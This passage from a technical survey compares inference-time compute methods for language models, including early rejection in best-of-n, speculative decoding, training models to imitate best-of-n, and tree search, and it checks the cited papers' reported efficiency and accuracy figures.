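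Cheshmi and colleagues also bound the chance of rejecting the best of N candidates by (N − 1)e^(−Δ²/4σ²), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected partial score and any other's, and σ measures the noise. With 512 candidates, Δ must be about six times σ to bring this bound below 5%. The gap is usually much smaller than that, so the bound usually can't guarantee a low chance of rejection when N is large.

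The paper claims 1.4 to 9 times fewer FLOPs with no loss of accuracy, but its detailed results are mixed. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with 64 candidates and compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

| Tokens before the check | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy | Llama compute | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 51.4% | 202 | 58.8% | 536 |
| 32 | 47.2% | 189 | 55.6% | 355 |
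| 64 | 51.2% | 185 | 59.3% | 263 |
| 128 | 51.3% | 139 | 66.1% | 195 |

With the 32-token check, Llama lost 4.2 percentage points for a 6% saving. On SAT-MATH with four candidates, the same check lowered its accuracy from 37.1% to 30.8%. The 128-token results look much better but are hard to explain. If steps are as short as the correlations imply, most have ended by 128 tokens and there is little left to skip. Cheshmi and colleagues argue that later checks let fewer weak candidates through, and that weak candidates go on to produce long text, which takes more compute. They also warn that early rejection may fail on tasks such as creative writing or code that needs backtracking, where a good result can start badly.

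### Selecting by agreement among hidden states

A reward model needs extra memory and compute, and it has to be trained. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, avoid using one with a method called ST-BoN, which picks one candidate very early and stops the others. They assume that the candidate most similar to the rest is the most likely to be correct.

The system first generates until all n candidates differ from one another, which usually takes few tokens. It then generates 20 more. At each of these steps it examines the hidden states, which are the vectors the model computes for every token at every layer. Averaging them over a candidate's tokens gives one vector h_l per layer, and the system summarizes how these vectors change from layer to layer in a single number:

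$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_l,h_{l+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)}-\frac{A(h_l,h_{l+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right),$$

where L is the number of layers, M the distance between two vectors and A the angle between them. The system picks the candidate with the smallest average squared difference between its F and the others'. This is simply the candidate whose F is closest to the batch average. The one picked most often over the 20-token window continues alone.

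In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, five candidates have all diverged from one another by token 18. The method generates all five up to token 38, then continues only the chosen one, which ends at token 359. This takes 5 × 38 + 321 = 511 tokens, 72% fewer than the 1,795 needed for five full responses of that length.

In their published abstract, Wang and colleagues report 50% lower latency and over 80% less memory use, not counting the model's weights. They also claim to match the performance of full best-of-n while reducing memory use multiplied by time by 70% to 80%, or to gain 3 to 4 points of accuracy when that product is equal. The 70% to 80% reduction is not comparable with savings in tokens or FLOPs. The baselines again used Hugging Face's generation function.

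In the preprint's tests with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ST-BoN with ten or more candidates could beat full best-of-n on GPQA, TheoremQA (which tests the use of theorems) and MMLU (general knowledge). It did slightly worse on MATH, especially against best-of-n with a process reward model trained for mathematics. That reward model was less reliable on the other tasks.

To test whether the early choice was better than a random one, Wang and colleagues grouped questions by how many of five candidates were correct. If two are correct, for example, a random choice succeeds 40% of the time. Choosing by F did better than chance, while choosing by similarity of wording or by the last layer's vectors alone stayed close to chance.

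ST-BoN favors typical responses, so it may do badly on hard questions where most attempts go wrong in the same way. It also keeps only one candidate, so it cannot correct an early mistake. Using ST-BoN would lose most of the value of a good verifier, which would have only one finished answer to score.

### Pruning long reasoning traces

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, so stopping a bad attempt early can save far more than it does in chat. Wrong attempts can also be longer. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) reports that on one AIME 2025 problem, incorrect attempts averaged 42,500 tokens and correct ones 35,300. In the same set-up, an attempt spent 40% of its time waiting rather than generating. The paper trains a small scorer on the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step and uses it to stop weak attempts before they finish.

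In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare four kinds of signal at one checkpoint. They start 64 attempts per question, pause them at 2,048 tokens, and finish only the top eight. Their own method, STOP, adds a few learned tokens to the end of each prefix and uses a small set of extra weights to turn the result into a probability of success. It reuses the language model's KV cache, so it doesn't process the prefix again. To create the training labels, they complete each training prefix 32 times and record how often the answer is right.

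The table gives the average accuracy of the attempts that gpt-oss-20b finished. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Signal | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all 64 finished | 75.3% | 71.0% | 48.1% | 65.6% |
| Similarity of the text | 73.3% | 69.2% | 45.8% | 66.4% |
| Separate judge model | 76.3% | 69.2% | 45.4% | not reported |
| Token-level confidence | 75.0% | 70.8% | 46.3% | 68.4% |
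| STOP | 77.5% | 75.4% | 52.9% | 77.5% |

STOP used 48% to 76% fewer tokens than finishing all 64 attempts. But dropping 56 attempts at random would save about as many tokens without changing average accuracy, so a signal should be judged by how much it improves accuracy. The other three signals were no more accurate than random selection in most of these comparisons.

The final answer here comes from a majority vote, and its accuracy also differs from average accuracy. With the same token budget, keeping half of the attempts with STOP raised gpt-oss-20b's voting accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90%, a gain of about two of the 30 problems. In a competition with 50 problems and a five-hour limit on one H100, gpt-oss-120b with tools scored 39 without pruning, 43 when STOP kept 8 of 16 attempts, and 42 when it kept 8 of 24.

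Scoring took little time. On an H100 with a 7-billion-parameter model, a STOP check took 0.20 seconds, 0.6% of the total time, and a separate judge took 1.13 seconds. Generating the prefixes took much more compute. On AIME 2025, the 64 prefixes account for about two thirds of the tokens that gpt-oss-20b still used after pruning.

Bi and colleagues offer a formula for the share γ of attempts to keep:

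$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \approx 11{,}700 \times \frac{C^{0.46}\,P^{0.40}}{T^{4.55}},$$

where C is the token budget, P the prefix length and T the typical length of an attempt, all in units of 1,024 tokens. For a budget of 158,000 tokens, a prefix of 2,048 and attempts of 8,650, it recommends keeping about one in ten. They fitted it to one 1.5-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, and it doesn't extend far. With the same budget and prefix, it recommends keeping more than 100% of the attempts once their typical length exceeds about 14,000 tokens. They also tested only a single checkpoint and no more than a few hundred attempts per question.

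Later checkpoints give better information but leave less computation to save. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), another hidden-state signal improved steadily as more of the attempt became visible, but it was usually close to full strength only at 75%. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) agrees that early confidence scores are unreliable, but argues that spending tokens on extra prefixes is worthwhile even if fewer attempts run to the end. Whether that holds for a given system depends on how well its scorer ranks the system's unfinished responses.

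### Choosing and auditing a schedule

An operator can test most schedules without generating anything new, by replaying them on a pool of finished responses.

1. Draw a pool of complete responses, for example 64 for each of 200 prompts, with the settings used in production. Score each one at several prefix lengths and at the end.
2. For each prompt and prefix length, compute Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of response pairs that the partial and final scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order. Average these values over prompts. Pooling all the responses into one calculation would inflate the figure, because some prompts simply have higher scores throughout.
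3. For each prefix length, find how often the eventual winner would survive at different values of α. A cautious first checkpoint is the shortest prefix at which it survives on 95% of prompts with α = 0.5. If no reasonably short prefix achieves this, try a smaller α or a different scorer.
4. Replay the whole schedule, including later rounds, and record the final score and the total cost with scoring included. Compare it with ordinary best-of-n at the same cost.

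The operator should also use the replay to check for a bias towards short responses. Speculative rejection compares the final scores of finished responses with the partial scores of unfinished ones. The refusal in the hacking example scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, so a short response that had already finished with a score of 4 would have ranked above it at the checkpoint. If this happens often, the operator can rank finished and unfinished responses separately.

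A schedule can stop working when the prompts, the language model or the scorer change, so it is worth auditing some rejected candidates in production. In the 512-candidate example, the system rejects 448 candidates per prompt. Finishing four of these, chosen at random, adds about 2,500 tokens, or 2%, to generation. Each audited candidate represents 112 rejected ones. If eight of the 4,000 candidates audited over 1,000 prompts beat the response the system returned, the system is rejecting about 0.9 better candidates per prompt, and the operator should move the first checkpoint later or lower α.

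This audit uses the same scorer as the system, so it detects only lost reward. To find out whether early rejection discards correct answers, the operator also needs trusted labels for a sample of the rejected candidates. That check matters more with larger starting batches, which increase the risk of over-optimization.

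## Using a draft model or training the model to imitate best-of-n

Early rejection saves tokens, but the large model still has to start every candidate. Developers can reduce the large model's computation further by having a small draft model write most of the candidates, or by training the large model so that a single sample resembles the best of n.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one parallel pass. The software accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give it. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft tokens and draws a replacement from a corrected version of the large model's distribution. This saves time, and the resulting text follows exactly the same distribution as text from the large model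 alone. Speculative rejection is a different method that stops low-scoring candidates early and uses no draft model.

Speculative decoding works best when the hardware has spare arithmetic capacity, but a large batch of candidates uses up that capacity. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) cites measurements in which an advanced version, EAGLE-2, generated up to 50% fewer tokens per second at larger batch sizes than the large model alone. Exact token matching also rejects steps that are worded differently from the large model's but mean the same thing. *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model can match the meaning of over half the reasoning steps of a 32-billion-parameter model. Newer methods therefore accept or reject whole steps.

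### Reward-guided speculative decoding

In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a process reward model for this decision. The draft model writes a step, and the large model replaces it if the step scores below a fixed threshold. They report up to 4.4 times fewer FLOPs than with the large model alone.

They also prove that a hard threshold gives the highest expected reward when the share of steps taken by the large model is limited. If the large model's expected reward is at least as high as the draft model's, they guarantee only that the combination does at least as well as the draft model.

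The threshold doesn't account for whether the large model would have written a better step. Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage*, found that when 70% of steps went to the large model, it rewrote about 40% of all steps with no gain in score, which was more than half of its work. They trained a small router to predict when the large model would do better, and report cutting latency by up to about half compared with earlier step-level methods at the same accuracy.

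### Guided speculative inference

Geuter and colleagues' guided speculative inference (GSI) draws n candidates for each reasoning step rather than n complete responses. It builds on soft best-of-n, which picks candidate yᵢ with probability proportional to e^(βr(x, yᵢ)), where r is the reward and x is the prompt plus the steps so far. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at very large β the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. They use rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 20, so a candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another is 7.4 times as likely to be picked.

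As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the ideal solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning described earlier, here called p*. It multiplies p, now the large model's probability for a whole step, by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the candidates come from a draft model with distribution q, the system can still approximate p* by weighting each one by

$$w_i=\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,e^{\beta r(x,y_i)}.$$

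The ratio p/q corrects for steps that the draft model proposes too often or too rarely. The large model can compute p for all the candidates in one parallel pass, which is much faster than generating them.

The full procedure for one step is:

1. The draft model writes n candidate steps.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the large model computes their probabilities.
3. The system picks one with probability proportional to its weight.
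4. It keeps this step if the tilted reward, r + (1/β) log(p/q), is at least 0.5.
5. Otherwise the large model writes n new candidates, and the system picks one by soft best-of-n.

In one of Geuter and colleagues' examples, the draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5, and the reward model scored this step 0.998. Its tilted reward was 0.148 because the large model was about 24 million times less likely than the draft model to write it. GSI rejected the step, and the large model wrote 5.4186 instead. Reward-guided decoding accepted the rounded step and got the problem wrong. Tilting the reward can also make GSI reject a correct step that the large model would have worded differently.

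### What the guarantee covers

Without the fallback in step 5, Geuter and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from p* to the method's output is at most ε if

$$n \ge \frac{(\chi^2+1)\,e^{2\beta R}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},$$

where R is the maximum reward and χ² is the average of (p/q − 1)² over the draft model's steps. It measures how badly the draft model covers what the large model would write. In their estimates it averaged 1.48 for one pair of models and 3.91 for another, but reached 155 in the worst case.

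For χ² = 2, R = 1, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound requires about 201 candidates per step. At β = 20, the value used in the experiments, it requires about 7 × 10¹⁸. A second theorem shows that, under further assumptions, the expected true reward of the version with the fallback approaches that of p* at a rate of 1/√n. That bound also contains a factor of e^(βR), which is about 485 million at β = 20. The theorems therefore show that the method is correct in the limit of large n, but the bounds are too loose to be useful at n = 16 or 256.

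### Measured results

Geuter and colleagues tested two pairs of models on five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. One pair was Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the other was Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored the steps. The table shows average accuracy and estimated seconds per problem, which is the average time per step multiplied by the average number of steps. The large-model and draft-model rows use soft best-of-n at every step, which is the same as ordinary sampling when n = 1.

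| Method | n | Qwen2.5 accuracy | Qwen2.5 seconds | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 | 58.2% | 3.6 | 67.5% | 13.7 |
| Large model | 4 | 61.3% | 5.8 | 68.9% | 20.7 |
| Large model | 16 | 62.1% | 9.9 | 69.4% | 45.1 |
| Large model | 64 | 62.4% | 21.5 | 69.6% | 119.7 |
| GSI | 4 | 59.5% | 4.6 | 65.2% | 15.0 |
| GSI | 16 | 60.0% | 8.2 | 66.9% | 33.3 |
| GSI | 64 | 60.7% | 21.4 | 67.0% | 93.9 |
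| Reward-guided | 4 | 57.8% | 3.3 | 60.8% | 11.2 |
| Reward-guided | 16 | 58.7% | 6.3 | 60.9% | 27.8 |
| Draft model | 16 | 57.8% | 5.4 | 58.5% | 26.4 |

Geuter and colleagues (ICLR 2026) claim that GSI has up to 28% lower latency than the large model, which matches the Qwen3 figures at n = 4. With Qwen2.5, the reduction is 22% at n = 4 but disappears by n = 64, and at n = 256 GSI takes about 16% longer than the large model.

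These savings are measured with both methods at the same n, where GSI is also less accurate. Using the large model with fewer candidates is usually better. With Qwen3, a single large-model sample per step was more accurate than GSI with 64 candidates and took less time than GSI with four. With Qwen2.5, the large model with four candidates was more accurate and faster than GSI with 16. GSI is a useful intermediate option only with four candidates on Qwen2.5.

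GSI also occupied three GPUs, one for each model, while the large model and its scorer need only two. A 28% shorter run on 50% more GPUs uses about 8% more GPU time, unless other requests can use the GPUs while they are idle.

Reward-guided decoding was faster than GSI at the same n but less accurate, especially with Qwen3. At n = 16 it accepted 97% to 98% of draft steps, compared with 82% to 92% for GSI. The best of many candidates nearly always passes a fixed threshold (0.7 here), so the method is close to using the draft model alone. A threshold that rises with n might improve it.

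*SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order, starting with the large model and switching to the draft model when the reward is high. Judging by the published accuracies, SPECS did slightly better than GSI on OlympiadBench and worse on MATH-500, but the two papers used different subsets of the problems.

### Fallbacks and poor draft models

If T_S and T_L are the times for one step with the draft model and the large model, including scoring, and the system accepts a share a of draft steps, one step of GSI takes roughly

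$$T \approx T_S+(1-a)\,T_L.$$

A draft model saves time only if a, the fraction of draft steps accepted, is greater than T_S/T_L. For Qwen2.5 at n = 4, T_S is 0.32 seconds and T_L is 0.57 seconds, so the system must accept more than 56% of draft steps. It accepted 77%, for which the formula gives 0.45 seconds per step, close to the measured 0.43. If a worse draft model lowered the acceptance rate to 50%, each step would take 0.61 seconds, longer than the 0.57 seconds it takes without a draft model.

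At n = 256, the times are 5.46 and 5.88 seconds, so the break-even acceptance rate is 93%. The gap is probably small because the reward model has to score 256 candidates whichever model wrote them. A smaller reward model would save more time here than a faster draft model.

Using several draft models may reduce the risk of a poor match. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, split the candidates among a mathematics model, a coding model and a general one. For each step that the large model might write, the guarantee then needs only one of the three to be able to produce it. On 100 problems from each of two benchmarks, accuracy was similar to that of GSI with the mathematics model alone, and their best-performing version took 3% to 10% longer per step. They also found little benefit from a large n. GSI solved 88% of the MATH-500 problems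 with three candidates per step and 87% with 192.

### Training the model to imitate best-of-n

The other approach moves most of the computation into training. Three methods from 2024, BoNBoN, variational best-of-n and BOND, train a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution, pₙ. This distribution gives a complete response y the probability pₙ(y) = n u(y)^(n−1) p(y), where p(y) is the original model's probability for y and u(y) is y's score percentile.

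The simplest way to approach this distribution is to draw n responses to each training prompt and fine-tune the model on the best one. With unlimited data this gives exactly pₙ, but Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement in practice. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst response. Under pₙ, the log-probability of the best response should rise relative to that of the worst by

$$(n-1)\big(\log u_{\text{best}}-\log u_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

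compared with the original model. On average log u is −1/n for the best response and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so the expected rise is

$$(n-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\right).$$

The target rise is 18.15 for n = 8. BoNBoN penalizes the squared difference between the actual rise and this target, and adds a small multiple of the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best response. Without the fine-tuning loss, training can reach the target by making both responses less likely, which tended to produce very long answers in Gui and colleagues' tests.

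Variational best-of-n minimizes the KL divergence from the trained model π to pₙ, which equals

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)-(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log u(y)]-\log n.$$

This is reinforcement learning with log u as the reward and a KL penalty of weight 1/(n − 1). It strongly discourages low-ranking responses because log u is very negative for them. Fine-tuning on the best responses minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalizes the model for giving too little probability to responses that best-of-n would return. BOND minimizes a weighted sum of the two directions.

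Gui and colleagues used their method, BoNBoN, to train Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, to imitate best-of-8 on dialogue prompts. One sample from the trained model had a win rate of about 85% against the original, compared with 88.9% for real best-of-8. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), so 85% corresponds to about 5.7 samples. Real best-of-8 has a KL divergence of about 1.20 nats from the original, and by their formula, any model with an 85% win rate must diverge by at least 0.90 nats. BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and estimated KL than the other training methods they tried, some of which nearly doubled the length of responses at a similar win rate.

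The same reward model ranked the training data and scored the resulting answers, so the 85% doesn't show that people would prefer them. The experiment also used a small model and short dialogues, and a current model may be easier or harder to train this way.

### The break-even point

Training pays for itself after

$$Q=\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{best-of-}n}-C_{\text{one sample}}}$$

queries. In the earlier example, an 8-billion-parameter model answers a 1,000-token prompt with 500-token responses. A single sample takes 24 trillion FLOPs, and best-of-8 takes 160 trillion with an equally large reward model that reuses its computation for the prompt. The trained model therefore saves 136 trillion FLOPs per query.

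Generating and scoring eight responses for one training prompt also takes 160 trillion FLOPs. One training pass over the best and worst responses takes about 144 trillion, because training uses roughly three times as many FLOPs per token as reading. Computing the original model's probabilities for both responses adds 48 trillion, for a total of 352 trillion per training prompt. The table uses the 106,754 prompts in Gui and colleagues' dialogue data and gives compute in trillions of FLOPs.

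| n | Cost per training prompt | Saved per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 288 | 72 | 427,000 |
| 8 | 352 | 136 | 276,000 |
| 16 | 480 | 264 | 194,000 |
| 128 | 2,272 | 2,056 | 118,000 |

A larger n reduces the number of queries needed to recover the compute spent on data preparation and training, but never below the number of training prompts, because preparing the data for one prompt takes as much compute as answering one query with best-of-n. At n = 8, a service with a million queries a day recovers that compute in about seven hours, while one with 1,000 a day needs nine months.

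Training the model saves compute overall only if it answers enough queries before the reward model changes. If developers replace the reward model every 30 days and retrain each time, the threshold is about 9,200 queries a day. If they replace it weekly, the threshold is about 39,500 queries a day.

These estimates are optimistic. If the trained model is only as good as best-of-6, it should be compared with best-of-6, which raises the break-even point from 276,000 to 361,000 queries. If developers instead need three training runs on the same data to get a good result, the break-even point rises from 276,000 to about 502,000. These figures exclude staff time and evaluation. On a server with idle capacity, the extra candidates also cost less than an estimate based on FLOPs, so removing them saves less.

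### What training gives up

An operator of best-of-n can choose n for each request, using 2 samples for a routine one and 64 for an important one. Training a model to imitate best-of-n fixes n in advance, although the operator can still draw several samples from the trained model and keep the best. If the model imitated best-of-8 perfectly, the best of two samples would have the same distribution as best-of-16. Real imitation is imperfect, so the result may fall short of best-of-16.

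Training also builds the scorer's errors into the weights. If a reward model turns out to score long or flattering answers too highly, an operator using best-of-n can replace it at once or lower n to limit over-optimization. A model trained to imitate best-of-n keeps the bias until someone retrains it or restores the original weights.

Training a model to imitate best-of-n loses more when a verifier, such as a test suite, is available. Best-of-n runs the tests on a patch before returning it, whereas a model trained on passing patches can still write one that fails. An operator can catch the failure by running the tests on the model's output, but needs more samples to fix it.

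## Tree search at equal compute

Best-of-n generates every candidate independently, so a good opening in one candidate doesn't help the others. Tree search scores partial solutions and uses new samples to continue the best ones. Early rejection also stops weak candidates, but it doesn't generate several continuations of a strong one.

The prompt is the root of the tree, and every other node adds one step, usually a line or paragraph of reasoning. A process reward model normally scores the steps.

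### Beam search and lookahead search

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use this form of beam search, with N candidates and a beam width of M:

1. Sample N first steps.
2. Score each one with the process reward model.
3. Keep the N/M highest-scoring prefixes.
4. Sample M next steps from each, which makes N prefixes again, and return to step 2 until the solutions are complete.

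With N = 16 and a width of 4, tree search keeps four prefixes per round and samples four continuations of each. Suppose a problem takes five steps, any wrong step ruins the solution, and the model gets each step right half the time if all the earlier ones were right. A single attempt then has a 1 in 32 chance of success, and best-of-16 includes a correct solution 40% of the time.

Beam search generates the same number of steps, 80. If the scorer always ranks correct steps above incorrect ones, the final 16 candidates include a correct one more than 99.9% of the time. If the scores are random, the final candidates include a correct one only 18% of the time, less than half as often as best-of-16. This happens because they share their early steps, including any mistakes in them.

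Lookahead search is meant to improve the scores given to prefixes. The model continues each prefix for up to k more steps at temperature 0, and the prefix gets the score at the end of that continuation. Snell and colleagues count this as N × (k + 1) generations for N candidates, so a budget of 64 allows only 16 candidates at k = 3.

### REBASE and Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search gives every surviving prefix the same number of continuations. REBASE (reward balanced search), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, introduced, gives more to prefixes with higher scores:

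1. Sample N first steps and score them.
2. Subtract the number of finished solutions from N to get the remaining budget B.
3. Give unfinished prefix j the following number of continuations, where R is the score and T a temperature (0.1 in their tests):

$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}}\right).$$

4. Sample and score these continuations, and return to step 2 until B is zero.

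If B is 16 and four prefixes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, they get 11, 4, 1 and 0 continuations.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can also return to a branch that it left earlier. It repeats four operations:

1. Start at the prompt and keep moving to the child s with the highest value of

$$Q(s) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln v(\text{parent})}{v(s)}},$$

until reaching a node with no children. Q is the average value found below a node, v is its number of visits, and C sets how strongly the search favors rarely visited nodes.

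2. Generate one or more children of that node.
3. Estimate their value with a scorer or by completing the solution.
4. Update Q and v for every node on the path back to the prompt.

### Which budgets and problems favor search

Snell and colleagues tested beam and lookahead search with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model from 2023, on 500 MATH problems. They first tried a process reward model trained on human labels for GPT-4's solutions, but its errors were easy to exploit even with best-of-n. They therefore trained one on PaLM's own solutions, labeling each step with the share of completions from it that reached the right answer.

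The experiments used budgets of up to 256 generations, with beam widths of 4 and √N and lookahead of one or three steps. Every method added up the scores of candidates that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total, so the baseline was a weighted vote rather than the plain best-of-n described in earlier sections.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind at large ones. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget. Its extra steps used more compute than their benefit justified, and stronger search also exploited the scorer's errors more. Some selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

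The best method also depended on how hard the problem was. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved them. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

They then chose the best search setting for each difficulty group on one half of the problems and tested it on the other half. With 16 generations, this did about as well as best-of-n with 64, a reduction of up to four times. At larger budgets, the advantage shrank if the system estimated difficulty from the reward model's scores instead of the true answers.

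The fourfold saving doesn't count the 2,048 samples per problem used to measure difficulty. That is about 43 times the 48 samples saved by using 16 generations instead of 64. Snell and colleagues acknowledge the omission and note that a system could reuse those samples in its search. To achieve the fourfold saving on a new question, an operator would need an accurate difficulty estimate that takes little compute.

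### REBASE with a larger scorer

Wu and colleagues report better results for search. The table compares REBASE with independent sampling on MATH-500. Both methods choose the final answer by a score-weighted vote. Compute is in units of 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

| Model | Method | Samples | Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Independent | 256 | 8.70 | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.36 | 45.0% |
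| Llemma-7B | Independent | 256 | 10.0 | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.48 | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | Independent | 64 | 12.1 | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B | REBASE | 32 | 7.08 | 49.2% |

The nearly sevenfold saving with Llemma-7B is so large partly because independent sampling had almost stopped improving. Going from 32 to 256 samples raised its accuracy by only two points. With 32 samples each, REBASE was 3.3 points more accurate than independent sampling and used 18% more compute. Choosing the highest-scoring solution instead of voting reduced that gain to 2.4 points.

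These figures also leave out the scorer, a 34-billion-parameter model, since the compute listed for 32 samples is exactly 32 times that of a single unscored answer. If the scorer keeps its own KV cache, including it barely changes the relative saving. If it instead reprocesses the whole prefix after every step, and solutions have ten equal steps, it processes 5.5 times as many tokens per solution as a single pass at the end. The saving with Llemma-7B then falls from 6.8 times to about 1.4 times, even without counting the problem text.

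The gains came mainly from harder problems (levels 3 to 5), as in Snell and colleagues' tests. On easier problems, REBASE and independent sampling were about equal. On short programming tasks, 16 REBASE samples matched 32 independent ones, using about half the generation compute. MCTS did worse than independent sampling at every budget, probably because it used so many tokens on exploration and left many solutions unfinished.

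### TreeBoN for open-ended responses

Essays and chat responses have no natural reasoning steps, and ordinary reward models can be poor at scoring unfinished text. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cuts responses into segments of equal length instead. By default, it generates 128 first segments, keeps the best 32, samples four continuations of each, and repeats the selection and sampling until the responses have four segments. This generates the same number of tokens as best-of-128.

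They take the partial score from a second language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For the first K tokens, the score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{k}\,\log\frac{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where π is the DPO model and p the model that writes the response. A prefix scores highly if preference training made its tokens more likely, and early tokens count most.

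On AlpacaFarm's everyday instructions, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's responses to those from best-of-128 about 62% to 64% of the time. The tree and the DPO score both seem necessary. The tree was only slightly better than best-of-n when an ordinary reward model replaced the DPO score, and results became much worse at 384 tokens when the DPO score was used without the tree.

TreeBoN with only eight initial candidates still won 55% of comparisons with best-of-128, using 6.3% of the compute. The result is less impressive because TreeBoN relies on a DPO model, and anyone who has that model can sample from it directly. Comparing TreeBoN with one or a few ordinary samples from the DPO model would show how much of the gain comes from search. The closest test by Qiu and colleagues used a different method, beam search guided by the DPO model's token probabilities. They also double the generation compute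 to account for scoring, but this seems to omit the final reward-model pass, which would add as much as 50% to their estimate.

TreeBoN's results on school maths problems depended on the length limit and the reward model. With a process reward model and 128 candidates, it solved 51.0% of problems at a limit of 192 tokens, compared with 43.7% for best-of-n. At 384 tokens, where most solutions fit, it solved 95.7% and best-of-n solved 97.3%. With a general reward model, however, TreeBoN was 9 points ahead at 576 tokens. Search may partly make up for a tight length limit or a weak final scorer.

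### Newer models and scorers

Later work confirms that no search method is best in every setting. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that search did better than best-of-n with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math families of process reward models, while best-of-n usually did better with Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow. Search also helped small language models more than large ones, for which best-of-n was better.

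Tree search may not help even with a scorer from one of the better families. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its matching process reward model and found that tree search did not beat best-of-n despite using more compute. The step scores became less reliable later in the solution.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with up to four beams and four continuations per beam, and changed only the scorer. With Math-Shepherd as the scorer, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gained 3.4 to 8.9 points of accuracy over a single sample. With perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that generated it, one model's accuracy stayed flat and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points. These tests don't show whether best-of-16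 would have done as well for the same compute.

They also derive a maximum useful number of candidates per round,

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where Δ is the average lead of the one correct candidate over the wrong ones and σ is the noise in the scores. A lead of 2.33σ allows about 16 candidates. But this is the point where the best wrong candidate's expected score catches up with the correct one's, not where search becomes worse than a single sample. In their model the correct candidate is still more likely to score highest than any particular wrong one, so selection beats a random choice at any n. The losses with perplexity may instead mean that it favors fluent but wrong steps.

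*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) compares methods at equal budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens per problem. Ordinary MCTS often starts new branches too late to finish them. The paper's variant, budget-guided MCTS, tracks the fraction of the budget left, ρ. As ρ falls, it multiplies the exploration bonus by ρ, adds a bonus for deeper nodes, and becomes less likely to open new branches. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three budgets.

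| Model and benchmark | Repeated sampling | MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hardest MATH-500 level | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hardest MATH-500 level | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, hardest MATH-500 level | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

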